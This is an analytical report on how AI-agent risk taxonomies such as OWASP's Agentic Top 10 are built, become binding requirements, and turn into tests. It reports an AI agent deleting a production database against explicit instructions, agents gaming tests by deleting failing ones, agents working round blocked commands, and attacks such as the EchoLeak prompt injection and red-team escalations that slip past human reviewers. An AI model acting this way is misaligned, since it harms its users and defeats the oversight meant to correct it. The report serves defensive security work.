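| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Whose authority the agent uses | Arguably. The attacker benefits from the employee's access but steals no credentials |
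| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | Where the weakness comes from | No. The email is not a component of the system |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | What the agent does | No. The attack needs no code on the host machine |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Where the attacker plants the content | Yes. The email sits in the mailbox until Copilot retrieves it |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Which channel the attacker uses | No. Only one agent takes part |
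| ASI08 Cascading Failures | How far the damage spreads | No. The fault stays within one assistant |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | What the person does | No. The employee does not take the harmful action |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | How the agent behaves overall | Arguably. Sending data out is no part of summarising a thread |

EchoLeak clearly fits three entries and arguably fits two more. The three describe successive steps of one attack. The attacker plants text where Copilot will retrieve it (ASI06), the text changes Copilot's goal (ASI01), and Copilot then misuses functions it has permission to use (ASI02). None of the ten entries is about the resulting leak of confidential data, although the LLM Top 10 has an entry for it.

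The entries overlap because they describe different kinds of things, as the middle column shows. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) say in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* that most AI risk taxonomies have this problem. Catalogues list "dataset bias", a mechanism, next to "discriminatory outcomes", a harm, and "lack of team diversity", a root cause. Eticas sells audits built on its own taxonomy, so it benefits from criticizing the alternatives, but anyone can check the criticism against the entries' titles.

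Overlap does less damage in a top-ten list than in a taxonomy, because a team that reads all ten entries will come across the defences against EchoLeak anyway. Fidelis Security notes that credential handling comes up in three of the entries and that limiting what one bad decision can reach comes up in four. Overlap causes more trouble when people must choose a single label, for instance on an incident form with one field. One company might file an attack like EchoLeak under ASI01 because planted text redirected the agent, while another might choose ASI06 because the text lay in a mailbox. Anyone who combined their forms would count two cases of the same problem as two different problems.

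### Misplaced advice in the 2025 LLM Top 10

When categories aren't clearly separated, advice can also end up in the wrong one. In January 2025 Rich Harang, who works on the security of language models and had contributed to the first LLM Top 10, reviewed the second in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. He thought the entry on data and model poisoning was not distinct enough from the supply-chain entry, and he noticed that one of the poisoning entry's examples was a case of prompt injection. The supply-chain entry was mostly about tampering, but one of its scenarios was an attack that recovers users' session data from a graphics processor's memory, which Harang would have moved to the entry on disclosure. He would also have split the entry on the databases from which models retrieve text among three others.

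Harang also considered some of the names misleading. He thought the instructions a developer gives a model, called the system prompt, are practically public, and the danger is that developers believe they are secret and put passwords or security rules in them. The name "System Prompt Leakage" suggests that the danger is someone reading the prompt, so a team that took it literally might spend its time hiding the prompt.

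Harang's most serious complaint was that the poisoning entry did not recommend access control on training data. He considers this the most important defence, since cleaning the data achieves little if someone can contaminate it again. The overlap between entries may have contributed to the omission, because each entry's writers could assume that the other covered it, but it may also have been a simple oversight. Harang stressed that these were one person's opinions and that the list was still a net good. OWASP has kept all ten subjects in the 2026 edition, so some of the boundaries he criticised probably remain.

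### The registry's decision rules

*The Agent Incident Registry* allows several codes for each record. Its 451 records within the scope of the Agentic Top 10 carry 964 codes, an average of 2.14, and 350 of them carry more than one. Allowing only one code per record would remove 513 of the 964. The shares of records under each code add up to 214% because a record counts once under every code it carries. Unlike OWASP's list, the registry also has a visible residual class, made up of another 36 records marked as out of scope. Most of them are failures of perception or planning in machines that do not use generative AI.

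The registry also keeps separate records of how each event became public, who or what acted, and whether anyone suffered real harm. This resembles the three questions of 1994. EchoLeak counts as demonstrated because no source documents harm to a customer, even though the title of the paper describing it calls it a "real-world" exploit. The deletion of a live database by a coding agent on the Replit platform in July 2025 counts as realised harm. A reader can therefore search for cases of goal hijack that hurt somebody, which the codes alone would not allow.

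Written rules should make the assignments repeatable, but nobody has yet measured whether they do. One curator made or settled the initial labels. A second person reviewed all the records but could see those labels, so the registry's team reports no agreement figure. Rules alone produced the codes for 175 records. A proper test would give the rules and the original sources to two people who had not seen any labels. Ordering the codes also takes judgement, because the registry stores the dominant one first, and sorting records by that first code brings back the single-label problem.

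The counts support fewer conclusions than their precision might suggest. Of the full catalogue's 487 records, 285 come from researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, and only five of those involve realised harm. The other 202 come from attacks in the wild and failures with no adversary, and 179 of those involve realised harm. The overall share of records with realised harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many records came from each group. A single research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative system acted, and none of those 75 involved realised harm. The catalogue also counts a large malware campaign and a single demonstration as one record each.

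*The Agent Incident Registry* also warns against using its figures to rank risks or vendors. Its team works for a company that sells security products for agents, which the paper discloses as a conflict of interest. The records are still useful for finding cases and checking whether a test suite leaves out a known kind of failure.

### A category for every action, but none for the danger

Assigning more codes to a case does not help if no code describes the dangerous part. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It used ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems, to classify what these users had done with Anthropic's models. All 13,873 recorded actions had a place in the catalogue, and together they covered 482 techniques and all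 14 tactics.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The only account they describe with a score of 100 belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disrupted. The group used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the number of techniques had a correlation of only 0.27 with the score and accounted for about 7% of its variation. The group stood out because it had an AI agent link the stages of the attack and decide what to do next, largely without human help, and ATT&CK had no identifier for this.

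The codes were of some use. The 54 accounts that used a model to move between machines inside a network had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues expect such markers to become less informative as more attackers adopt the same techniques.

A complete classification can miss a risk because it sorts actions one at a time. Suppose one attacker asks a model for help with five commands and runs them over a week, deciding after each what to try next. A second attacker gives the target to an agent, which runs the same five in ten minutes and chooses each one from the result of the last. If *f* is the rule that gives every action a code, both operations have the same record:

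*f*(*a*₁), *f*(*a*₂), *f*(*a*₃), *f*(*a*₄), *f*(*a*₅).

No calculation based only on these codes can distinguish the two operations. Finer codes for single actions would not help, because speed and the absence of a human decision-maker are properties of the whole operation. Agent failures can have the same structure, as when an agent leaks a confidential file through two steps that each look harmless.

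The study's limits make its main finding look neater than it is. Guru and colleagues selected accounts with enough detail to apply ATT&CK, and extracted the techniques from summaries of each account's activity. Anything that was not a technique had little chance of becoming one of the 13,873 observations, so the perfect fit is partly a product of the method. The risk score also includes how much the model contributed to the harm, so an attacker who gives a whole operation to an agent will tend to score highly for that reason alone. The evidence about chaining comes mainly from one campaign. It supports the claim that the catalogue lacked an important feature, but it does not show how much of the danger that feature explains.

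Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover such behaviour. A new technique called "autonomous chaining" would at least make it searchable, but a separate field for each operation would suit the problem better. *The Agent Incident Registry* already has such a field, with four levels of autonomy from assistant to fully autonomous. It bases the level on what the agent did, not on the vendor's description of the product. EchoLeak is at the lowest level because Copilot was answering its user's request. Replit's agent is semi-autonomous because it issued several important commands without approval for each, though within a task the user had given it.

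The effect of autonomy on harm is hard to measure even when a registry records each system's level of autonomy. Among the registry's records of generative systems that acted, the share with realised harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous agents. But most records about assistants come from researchers who reported a weakness before anyone was harmed. When the registry's team used the full catalogue and gave every level the same mix of sources, the shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no clear rise.

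### Harm without an attacker

Landwehr and colleagues defined security flaws as conditions that can cause denial of service or the unauthorised disclosure, destruction or modification of data. "Unauthorised" is fairly clear when a person either has permission or lacks it. It is harder to apply to agents, because an agent can have the technical access to do something it has been told not to do. Replit's agent, for example, reportedly deleted a database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions to leave everything alone.

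OWASP files this incident under ASI10 (Rogue Agents), the closest entry in the Agentic Top 10 to misalignment, in which a model pursues objectives that its developer or operator did not intend. The case also meets the registry's rule for ASI02, since the agent used a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges. The order of the codes affects how an organisation understands the failure, because "tool misuse" suggests narrowing permissions and "rogue agent" suggests investigating why the model ignored its instructions.

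ASI10 covers three different situations. Fidelis Security describes it as an agent leaving its intended scope, whether after a compromise or on its own. The registry's rule adds agents that an adversary operates, so the agent in the espionage campaign could receive the same code as Replit's, even though it was doing what its operator wanted. The immediate response may be similar in all three situations, because someone has to stop the agent and revoke its access, but the later work differs. A compromised agent requires a search for the point of entry, a misaligned one requires changes to the model or its instructions, and one operated by a criminal requires the provider to find and ban the account. OWASP's February 2025 threat list had a separate item for misaligned and deceptive behaviours (T7), but the Agentic Top 10 has no entry of that name.

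NIST defines security risks by their effect on the system. Its January 2026 request for information counts the behaviour of an uncompromised model as a security risk if it threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability. NIST's two examples are models that pursue misaligned objectives and models that show specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal wording of a goal in an unintended way. An agent that deletes failing tests so that a program appears to pass would qualify, because it damages the integrity of the code, but an agent that talks a customer into an unsuitable purchase probably would not. The request also excludes the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks, so comments about the espionage campaign would have been outside its scope.

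Definitions of an incident often fit authorised agents poorly. The European Union's duty to report exploited vulnerabilities may not cover an agent that uses permissions its owner gave it, and the "control incident" category from NIST, the NSA and CISA could cover Replit but not EchoLeak. A company could therefore need different procedures for two serious failures on the same OWASP list. If it has only the procedure for attacks, it might not investigate the other failure.

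Regulators could try to close the gap by defining an incident as any harmful action that goes against the agent's instructions. Replit's agent would be an easy case, since the order was explicit. But people often give agents instructions such as "clear out the old files" and discover only later that they disagree about which files were old. Two investigators could reasonably differ about whether the agent disobeyed. The wider definition would cover more of the relevant cases, but people would apply it less consistently.

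### Whether security lists should stay narrow

Harang wrote that Misinformation, an entry in the LLM Top 10, is not strictly a security issue. He did not object to its content and agreed that developers should know about the problem, but he did not think it belonged on a list of security risks. There are good practical reasons for this view. Security teams know how to control access, patch software and trace intruders, but none of this makes a model more truthful. A list limited to ten entries also has to leave out one attack for each failure of another kind that it includes.

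Attackers and accidents call for different standards of defence. A filter that stops 99% of hostile inputs may be nearly useless, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through. With accidental errors, nobody is searching for the remaining 1%, so preventing 99% of them is a great improvement. Teams that treat both as "security risks" may apply the wrong standard to one of them.

Some misaligned behaviour, however, looks more like an attack than an accident. An agent that tries other routes to finish its task when a command is blocked is also searching for gaps in the defences. Engineers would need to plan for this much as they plan for an intruder, which is a good reason to keep it on a security list even if false answers belong elsewhere. Narrow permissions, backups and approval for destructive commands, for example, work against both intruders and misaligned agents.

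A list limited to attacks would also leave out harm that involves no adversary. *The Agent Incident Registry* contains 81 records of a generative system that acted and caused realised harm, and 34 of these (42%) had no adversary. That share applies only to the registry, and many of the 34 may be ordinary mistakes with no misaligned objective behind them. But the losses are documented, and someone has to be responsible for preventing more of them.

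A narrow security list is reasonable if another list covers the remaining risks and someone is responsible for using it. OWASP could produce both, since it describes the field of its generative AI project as "security and safety risks", while Sotiropoulos and colleagues present the Agentic Top 10 as a list of security risks. Most companies that use agents have a security team, but fewer have anyone responsible for misalignment. For now, fewer people would probably read the Rogue Agents entry if it moved to a separate safety list. OWASP could keep the entry and separate its cases by whether an attacker was involved, as the registry does for its incidents, so that readers who want only the security cases can filter out the others.

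## How a voluntary list becomes a requirement

A badly drawn category does limited harm while people are free to ignore it. Nobody has to follow the Agentic Top 10, but a voluntary list can become an obligation without its publisher doing anything. Other frameworks cite the list, vendors label product features with its identifiers, and customers copy those labels into the questionnaires they send to suppliers. Government buyers, certifiers and insurers may then ask for the same labels, and a court may treat the list as a measure of reasonable care.

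### How far the agent lists have come

The best documented step is citation. In their launch post for the Agentic Top 10, Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that NVIDIA's safety and security framework for agents draws heavily on OWASP's threat modelling guide, and that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's threat list or build it into products. These are OWASP's own claims, and they concern earlier documents, because the Agentic Top 10 came out on the same day as the post.

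FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has since cited the Agentic Top 10 in an AI governance framework that banks can adopt. The framework links to six of the ten entries, leaving out tool misuse, identity abuse, cascading failures and rogue agents. It may cover those subjects under other names, but a bank that follows only the links would miss them.

Customer questionnaires are private, so outsiders can't easily tell how many suppliers already have to answer questions about ASI01 to ASI10.

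OWASP began offering certification at the launch. Through its Agentic Adoption Challenge, it promises "recognition, certification" and a showcase at the RSAC security conference to organisations that put the list into practice. The post gives no criteria for certification.

Independent audit schemes also spread risk categories. Galdon Clavell and colleagues map one risk, the leaking of personal information, to seven outside frameworks, including the EU AI Act and AIUC-1, a standard for auditing AI agents. They argue that mapping the risk once provides evidence for all seven "at the conceptual level". An audited company then avoids repeating work, but if one scheme changes the category, its match with the others has to be checked again. The mapping does not show that AIUC-1 requires anyone to follow OWASP's list.

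In government procurement, NIST guidance could become mandatory more directly than an OWASP list, because federal agencies must already use SP 800-53 and an overlay for agents would reach them through that duty. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology and communications companies, opposes prescriptive rules for agents but asked the government to use its "procurement power" to promote systems that are secure by design. Its proposal does not name a list of agent risks as the test for such systems.

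The use of agent lists by insurers and courts is still a prediction, which Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) make in *Securing AI Agent Systems* without giving examples. The closest precedent in CCIA's filing is a 2016 Federal Trade Commission article, which CCIA cites to show that NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework fits with the commission's data security enforcement. This does not make the framework compulsory, but a company under investigation would want to show that it had followed it.

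### The Web Top 10 in the payment card standard

The Web Top 10, a voluntary list, has already become part of a requirement. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require businesses that handle card data to follow a security standard called PCI DSS. Version 1.1 of the *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard*, from September 2006, required businesses to develop web applications using guidelines such as OWASP's and to prevent ten kinds of flaw. The ten match those in OWASP's 2004 edition, in the same order.

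SC Media's *Shedding some light on PCI DSS* describes the original rule as "relatively easy to understand", because it amounted to testing for the OWASP top 10. A shop with no security staff could give a contractor those ten named flaws to look for, which was more useful than an instruction to write secure software.

The copied list was hard to keep up to date. OWASP published a new edition in 2007, but version 1.1 of the standard kept the old list for more than a year afterwards. By July 2009, the standard had the 2007 list and a note requiring businesses to use the current version if the "OWASP guide" changed (PCI Security Standards Council, *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures*, version 1.2.1, 2009).

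Coates (2009) explained in *PCI Requirements Soon Change Per New OWASP Top 10* that a release candidate would have no effect, but once OWASP published the final edition, compliance would "immediately require" defences against everything in it. On this reading, a group of volunteers could change the contractual duties of every business that takes cards online, with no notice period. The reading is natural, but OWASP also published a separate development guide, and it is unclear which document the note refers to.

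The Council stopped copying OWASP's list in the next version. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI DSS Requirements and Security Assessment Procedures* (2010) names OWASP as one of several examples of industry best practice. Buffer overflows, which OWASP had dropped in 2007, returned to the Council's list, probably because the requirement now covered all applications and not just web applications. The Council also added a catch-all for any vulnerability that a business rates as high.

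The next table compares six versions of the standard with the OWASP edition that was current when each came out.

| PCI DSS version | OWASP edition | Flaws or attacks in the secure coding requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1, September 2006 | 2004 | OWASP's ten, in the same order |
| 1.2.1, July 2009 | 2007 | OWASP's ten, in the same order |
| 2.0, October 2010 | 2010 | Nine items chosen by the Council |
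| 3.2, April 2016 | 2013 | Ten items, with broken authentication restored |
| 3.2.1, May 2018 | 2017 | The same ten as in 2016 |
| 4.0.1, June 2024 | 2021 | Five broad kinds of attack and a catch-all |

The copied list was more than two and a half years old when version 1.1 came out and about two years old when version 1.2.1 did. Later versions lagged on individual entries. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry (PCI) Data Security Standard* (2018) repeats the ten items from the 2016 version unchanged. Six months before the 2018 version, OWASP had removed cross-site request forgery from its own list and added insecure deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data that an attacker may have altered. The Council's list does not name this flaw.

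An outdated entry does little harm if the defence takes little work, as it does for request forgery, but a missing entry matters more. The Council tried to limit the damage by telling businesses to follow current best practices and calling its own ten items a minimum. However, assessors worked through a form with a row for each numbered item, so businesses had good reason to concentrate on those rows. By 2018, a separate requirement also made the list the minimum scope for security reviews of public web applications.

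The PCI Security Standards Council dropped the numbered list in version 4 of its standard. The *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires methods to prevent common attacks, "including but not limited to" injection and attacks on data, cryptography, business logic and access control. The requirement no longer mentions OWASP, although the guidance on code review still recommends an OWASP document. A business can also use its own methods if they meet the stated objective, which here is that common attacks cannot exploit its custom software.

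Broad categories need less revision because a new technique will usually fit one of them, but they help beginners less and still leave disputes over boundaries. The Council puts cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in another user's browser, under business logic, while OWASP has treated it as a form of injection since 2021.

The slow updates probably did only modest harm, because web applications kept having much the same flaws. Injection, cross-site scripting and poor access control appear in some form in all six versions. A similar delay would be more serious for agents. A two-year-old agent list would now be older than OWASP's first threat list for agents.

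Anyone who writes an agent list into a contract will face the same choice. A requirement that names a fixed edition will go out of date, while one that names the latest edition gives OWASP's editors power over people who never agreed to their decisions. If the 2009 wording had still applied in 2017, the disputed entry on "Insufficient Attack Protection" could have become a duty for card businesses as soon as OWASP adopted it. In 2006, 2010 and 2024, the Council introduced new requirements as best practice and made them binding after a stated date. A contract could do the same with new editions of an agent list, giving suppliers time to prepare and customers time to object.

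### The Orange Book

The US Defense Department published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 and a revised edition on 26 December 1985 (NIST, 1985). The Orange Book defined classes of computer systems based on their protections and how thoroughly their makers could demonstrate them. Evaluators at a centre within the National Security Agency decided which class a product belonged in.

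The department wanted to let people with different security clearances share one computer. It turned to mandatory access control, in which the system labels every file and user and stops secrets from reaching anyone without clearance, even if the file's owner wants to share them. The lower classes, C1 and C2, required only discretionary control, in which owners decide who can see their files. The officials in charge expected companies to start at C2 and move up as demand grew.

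This didn't happen. The table adds up the yearly figures in Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015). The counts include repeated evaluations of the same product.

| Class | Title | Evaluations completed, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Discretionary security protection | 1 |
| C2 | Controlled access protection | 32 |
| B1 | Labeled security protection | 28 |
| B2 | Structured protection | 6 |
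| B3 | Security domains | 5 |
| A1 | Verified design | 4 |

Only 15 of the 76 evaluations were at B2 or above, the classes the programme's leaders cared about most. Lipner attributes this mainly to weak demand from government and other customers. Digital Equipment cancelled its high-security evaluation in 1990 because the market was too small, and IBM gave a B2 operating system away to a consulting firm instead of continuing to sell it.

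Evaluation was also slow and expensive, partly because the categories were vague. An early draft had named example systems for each class, but the final text did not. IBM's security product RACF, which the draft had given as an example for C2, received only C1 in 1984, probably because it did not guarantee that new files would contain no data from deleted ones. IBM could have foreseen this from the text, but other disputes were harder to predict. The C2 rules applied to "named objects", and vendors and evaluators disagreed about whether channels between running programs counted.

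An online forum on the criteria gathered more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. In one from 1988, "security relevant" covers "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security". Evaluators also began to demand extensive design documents, even for the criteria's lower classes. Vendors hired people to write these documents for the evaluators, but they were of little use to the developers.

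Networks caused a different problem. Schaefer, who had worked on the criteria at the evaluation centre, writes in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the classes were "explicitly directed to standalone computer systems". A Navy experiment with email for users at several clearance levels found that a system built on the Orange Book's model of mandatory control was almost unusable. This kind of email became a routine part of work once offices connected their computers.

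One vendor built a distributed system with a separate computer used only for administration. No ordinary user or untrusted program could reach that computer, but the evaluators still required the internal barriers they expected in a shared machine. They were applying a rule that made sense for an older design to a system that did not have the problem the rule addressed.

*Appendix C. The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria*, from an O'Reilly book on computer security, says that a standard becomes important very quickly when the government both writes it and buys the products, and that it then stays in force for a long time. Lipner's figures partly support this. A 1987 policy required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 24 evaluations in the eight years to 1991 and 52 in the next seven. Government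 buyers could thus get companies to evaluate products they already sold, but could not create a market for more secure designs.

Most major vendors sought Orange Book C2 evaluations for their operating systems, and the features C2 required are now common. The programme also made companies take security more seriously and led, after about 20 years, to international cooperation on evaluation. Lipner leaves open whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway. He concludes that the harm probably outweighs the good, because researchers and companies put years of work into mandatory controls and paperwork that few customers wanted. He reviewed the criteria before publication, so he is partly judging his own work, but he checked his memory against documents and found it wrong on several points.

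*Musings on a Book of Orange*, a blog post written for the Orange Book's thirtieth anniversary, is less critical. It calls the classes well thought out. It describes the fixed packages as a strength but also a problem, because they did not suit other kinds of system. An agent list carries less of this risk. ASI03, for example, covers the risk that an agent may misuse credentials, but lets engineers decide how to prevent it. A certificate that prescribed one way of issuing credentials to agents would be much closer to the Orange Book.

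### Who gains from the chosen design

Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed the comments that NIST received on agent security in March 2026. They argue that voluntary frameworks "rarely stay voluntary in effect". They expect that once NIST publishes a standard, courts will use it as a benchmark in negligence cases, agencies will put it into procurement rules, and insurers will use it when deciding whom to cover. A company could still legally ignore the standard, but it would lose business and find it harder to defend itself in court.

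They also argue that a standard built around one design favours the companies whose products already match it. Their main example is agent identity. Several companies want each agent to have its own verifiable credentials, and some are promoting their own systems as the foundation. If NIST chose one, everyone else would have to build to it, and its designer would gain a lasting advantage. Compliance costs would weigh more heavily on smaller firms.

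Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that GoDaddy, which sells internet domain names, has put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production. In its comments to NIST, GoDaddy also proposed a naming service tied to domain names. Most of OWASP's other examples of adoption involve companies citing a shared vocabulary, which a rival can use just as easily. But a naming service is a design, and its early operators would benefit if NIST made it the default.

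Wallsten and Oh Lam concede that capture does not look like a major issue now. The comments came from model developers, cloud platforms, identity companies and many others, and no layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the framework. This is reassuring about how the standard will be written, but the advantage they describe would begin after one party's version had been adopted.

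PCI DSS is a precedent both for a voluntary list becoming a contractual duty and for a type of product gaining a lasting place in a standard. From 2006 the card industry let businesses protect web applications either by having them reviewed or by installing an application firewall, and firewalls were still a named option in 2018. The Orange Book, by contrast, shows that being the chosen design is valuable only if the obligation reaches enough buyers. Companies that built what the government had asked for gained little because too few customers were willing to buy it. Neither precedent offers evidence about negligence cases or insurance.

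### Extending the older frameworks

The most common request in the comments was to extend existing frameworks instead of creating a separate one for agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that it came from Amazon, Microsoft, Hitachi and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, among others. They want NIST to add profiles or overlays for agents to documents such as SP 800-53 and the Cybersecurity Framework. Many of the companies already have staff, software and audits organised around these documents, so the request also protects their investment.

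Extending existing controls to agents has advantages. Assessors already know these controls, many of which suit agents without much change. Commenters' most frequent recommendations included two familiar practices, least privilege and isolating the code a program runs. NIST could also revise an overlay for agents without reopening the whole catalogue. If the categories proved wrong, agencies could drop the overlay and keep the underlying controls.

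But extending an older framework does not avoid lock-in, because it makes more people depend on that framework. It can also hide a poor fit, as it did with the Orange Book. NIST lists five companion guides to the book published between March 1988 and October 1989, on subjects from configuration management to formal verification. Each guide may have helped, but the classes they explained still assumed a standalone computer.

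Many commenters agreed that NIST's identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Anthropic and Microsoft said that the definitions of an incident in NIST's response guidelines and in FISMA, the federal information security law, do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. An overlay could require more logging or narrower permissions for such an agent, but it would not change those definitions. NIST can rewrite its own guidelines, but only Congress can change the definition in FISMA.

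## How categories turn into tests

A requirement to address a risk category has little effect until somebody checks whether products meet it, usually by running a set of tests. Testers collect example attacks in the category, turn them into test cases or scanner rules, run these and calculate a pass rate. A vendor can then count the categories that have tests and advertise the total as coverage. Each step discards information, so a product can be advertised as covering a category and still fail against most of the attacks in it.

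### From a category to a test

Promptfoo, an open-source red teaming tool, has a preset for the Agentic Top 10. A developer adds "owasp:agentic" to a configuration file, and the tool generates tests for all ten entries. Promptfoo's documentation lists a few attack scenarios for each entry and the plugins that produce the attacks. The scenarios and plugins match well for ASI06 (Memory and Context Poisoning). In one scenario, an attacker poisons the agent's memory through repeated interactions, and one of the three plugins tests for memory poisoning.

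The fit is looser for three other entries.

| Entry | One of the scenarios | Plugins |
|---|---|---|
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A malicious tool package runs hidden functions | Indirect prompt injection, MCP |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An attacker forges messages that suggest a consensus | Indirect prompt injection, hijacking, imitation |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Invented API endpoints lead to data leaks | Hallucination, misinformation, divergent repetition |

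The ten entries list 33 plugins in total, 22 of them distinct. ASI04 and ASI07 have none of their own, and the one for indirect prompt injection appears under four entries. Some reuse is reasonable because the entries overlap, but one good filter can then improve the results under four headings. Judging by their names, the plugins for ASI08 test for false or repetitive output. Promptfoo maps ASI08 to Misinformation in the LLM Top 10, which may explain the choice. A false statement can start a cascade, but a tester has to follow it into later steps or other agents to learn whether it spreads.

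Even a detailed taxonomy leaves testers a lot of freedom. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) describes 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, which teams can use to design red-team tests. The level below subtechniques is procedures, the exact instructions and tools for an attack. Cisco does not count procedures because they are too numerous and change too quickly. But a test has to be a procedure, so two testers who start from the same subtechnique may write very different tests.

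Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* advises companies to treat four of its seven new categories, including goal hijacking, as "mandatory test classes" for any agent that handles production data or is open to outside input. It later advises red teamers to treat all seven as mandatory. Microsoft also calls the taxonomy "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist" and recommends asking whether each failure can occur in a given system. The two kinds of advice are compatible, but a list of mandatory tests is much easier to copy into a contract than advice to think about one's own system. A team that tested only the new categories would also miss the bypassing of human approval, the failure Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently, because it was already in the first version of the taxonomy.

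### From a test to a pass

Bernstein, an open-source program that coordinates agents, checks their prompts and tool calls with one detector for each code from ASI01 to ASI10. According to Bernstein's *OWASP ASI01-10 detector pack*, a detector that does not receive the data it needs reports a pass. A program that supplies data for only two detectors therefore automatically passes the other eight. The developers disclose this, but someone who sees only the ten results cannot tell whether an agent passed a check or was never checked. A separate "not tested" result would solve the problem.

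Two of the detectors also check for something different from the OWASP entries whose codes they use. OWASP's ASI08 is Cascading Failures, but Bernstein uses the code for agents that exceed a budget of tokens, money or repeated steps. OWASP's ASI09 is Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, but Bernstein's detector checks for tool calls missing from the audit log. Both checks are useful, but passing them reveals little about the risks OWASP described. Stable identifiers make it easy to combine results from different tools, even when the tools test for different things and their results should be kept separate.

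Percentage scores are unreliable for categories with few test cases, even when the tests are sound. *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work* (2026) reports how many known software vulnerabilities a conventional scanner and several AI agents found in each of 14 classes. The largest class has 19 vulnerabilities and the smallest has one, so a tool can only score 0% or 100% on the smallest. Six classes have fewer than five, and the paper tells readers to treat those results as counts rather than rates.

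Similar totals can also hide differences within a category. Snyk's scanner found 89 of the 108 vulnerabilities and one of the AI agents found 85. But the scanner found all 11 open redirects, in which a trusted site forwards visitors to an address chosen by an attacker, while the agent found five.

### What ten out of ten can mean

Suppose a test suite for the Agentic Top 10 has 100 tests, 82 for ASI01 and two for each of the other nine entries. Its maker can truthfully claim that it covers all ten categories. An agent that passes every test for ASI01 and fails all the others scores 82% overall, but the average of its ten category scores is 10%.

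An agent that passes all 100 tests has still shown little about nine of the categories. If the tests in a category were a random sample of possible attacks, an agent that fails against a share *p* of those attacks would pass *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate that a perfect score leaves plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

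| Tests passed without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 82 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% |

An agent can therefore pass twice and still fail against three quarters of the attacks in the category. Even the 3.6% is optimistic, because attackers look for attacks that work rather than choosing at random.

The suite also leaves out every attack that moves from one category to another, such as memory poisoning followed by tool misuse, because each of its 100 tests stays within one category. None of the 90 ordered pairs that ten categories form is tested as a sequence. EchoLeak moved between categories in this way, and most records in *The Agent Incident Registry* carry more than one code, although some of these codes describe the same step in different ways.

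Microsoft has more direct evidence from a year of attacking deployed agents. Its red team often combined prompt injection with memory poisoning. It also got past human reviewers through a series of small escalations, none of which clearly called for a review. Microsoft concludes that testing the model alone will not reveal some of these failures and that testers must run multi-step attacks against the whole system. One test for every ordered pair of categories would add 90 tests to the suite, and one for every ordered sequence of three different categories would add 720. Most teams will have to choose which combinations to test, and those that recur in incident records are a good place to start.

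Claims about covering risk categories rarely contain much detail. Akto, a security vendor, advertises more than 4,000 probes that map to every category in three OWASP top-ten lists. The probes may be well distributed, but the claim would also be true if 29 of the 30 categories had only one probe each. By contrast, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* lists three categories as only partly covered because its benchmark does not include every variant OWASP names.

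### A guardrail that reads one message at a time

*SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes a set of guardrail models from Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. A guardrail checks an agent's inputs or outputs and blocks what looks dangerous. These models read one user message or one response at a time, so they can work in about 50 milliseconds without storing earlier messages. Their taxonomy covers six of the ten entries in the Agentic Top 10 and eight of the 17 threats in version 1.1 of OWASP's threat list.

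SingGuard attributes all the omissions to its rule that a risk must be detectable in one message. The table groups the omitted items by what a checker would need to see to detect them.

| Information needed | Missing from the Agentic Top 10 | Missing from the threat list |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents, or several steps of a task | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI08 Cascading Failures | T5 cascading hallucinations; T12 communication poisoning; T14 human attacks on multi-agent systems |
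| The agent's task and its actions so far | ASI10 Rogue Agents | T7 misaligned and deceptive behaviours; T13 rogue agents |
| The system's components and protocols | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | T16 protocol flaws; T17 supply-chain compromise |
| The logs or the queue of approval requests | None | T8 untraceability; T10 overwhelming the human reviewer |

An attacker who floods a reviewer with 500 requests can make each one look harmless, so a guardrail that checks them separately has nothing to detect. Similarly, a command to delete a file may be correct or disastrous depending on what the user asked for.

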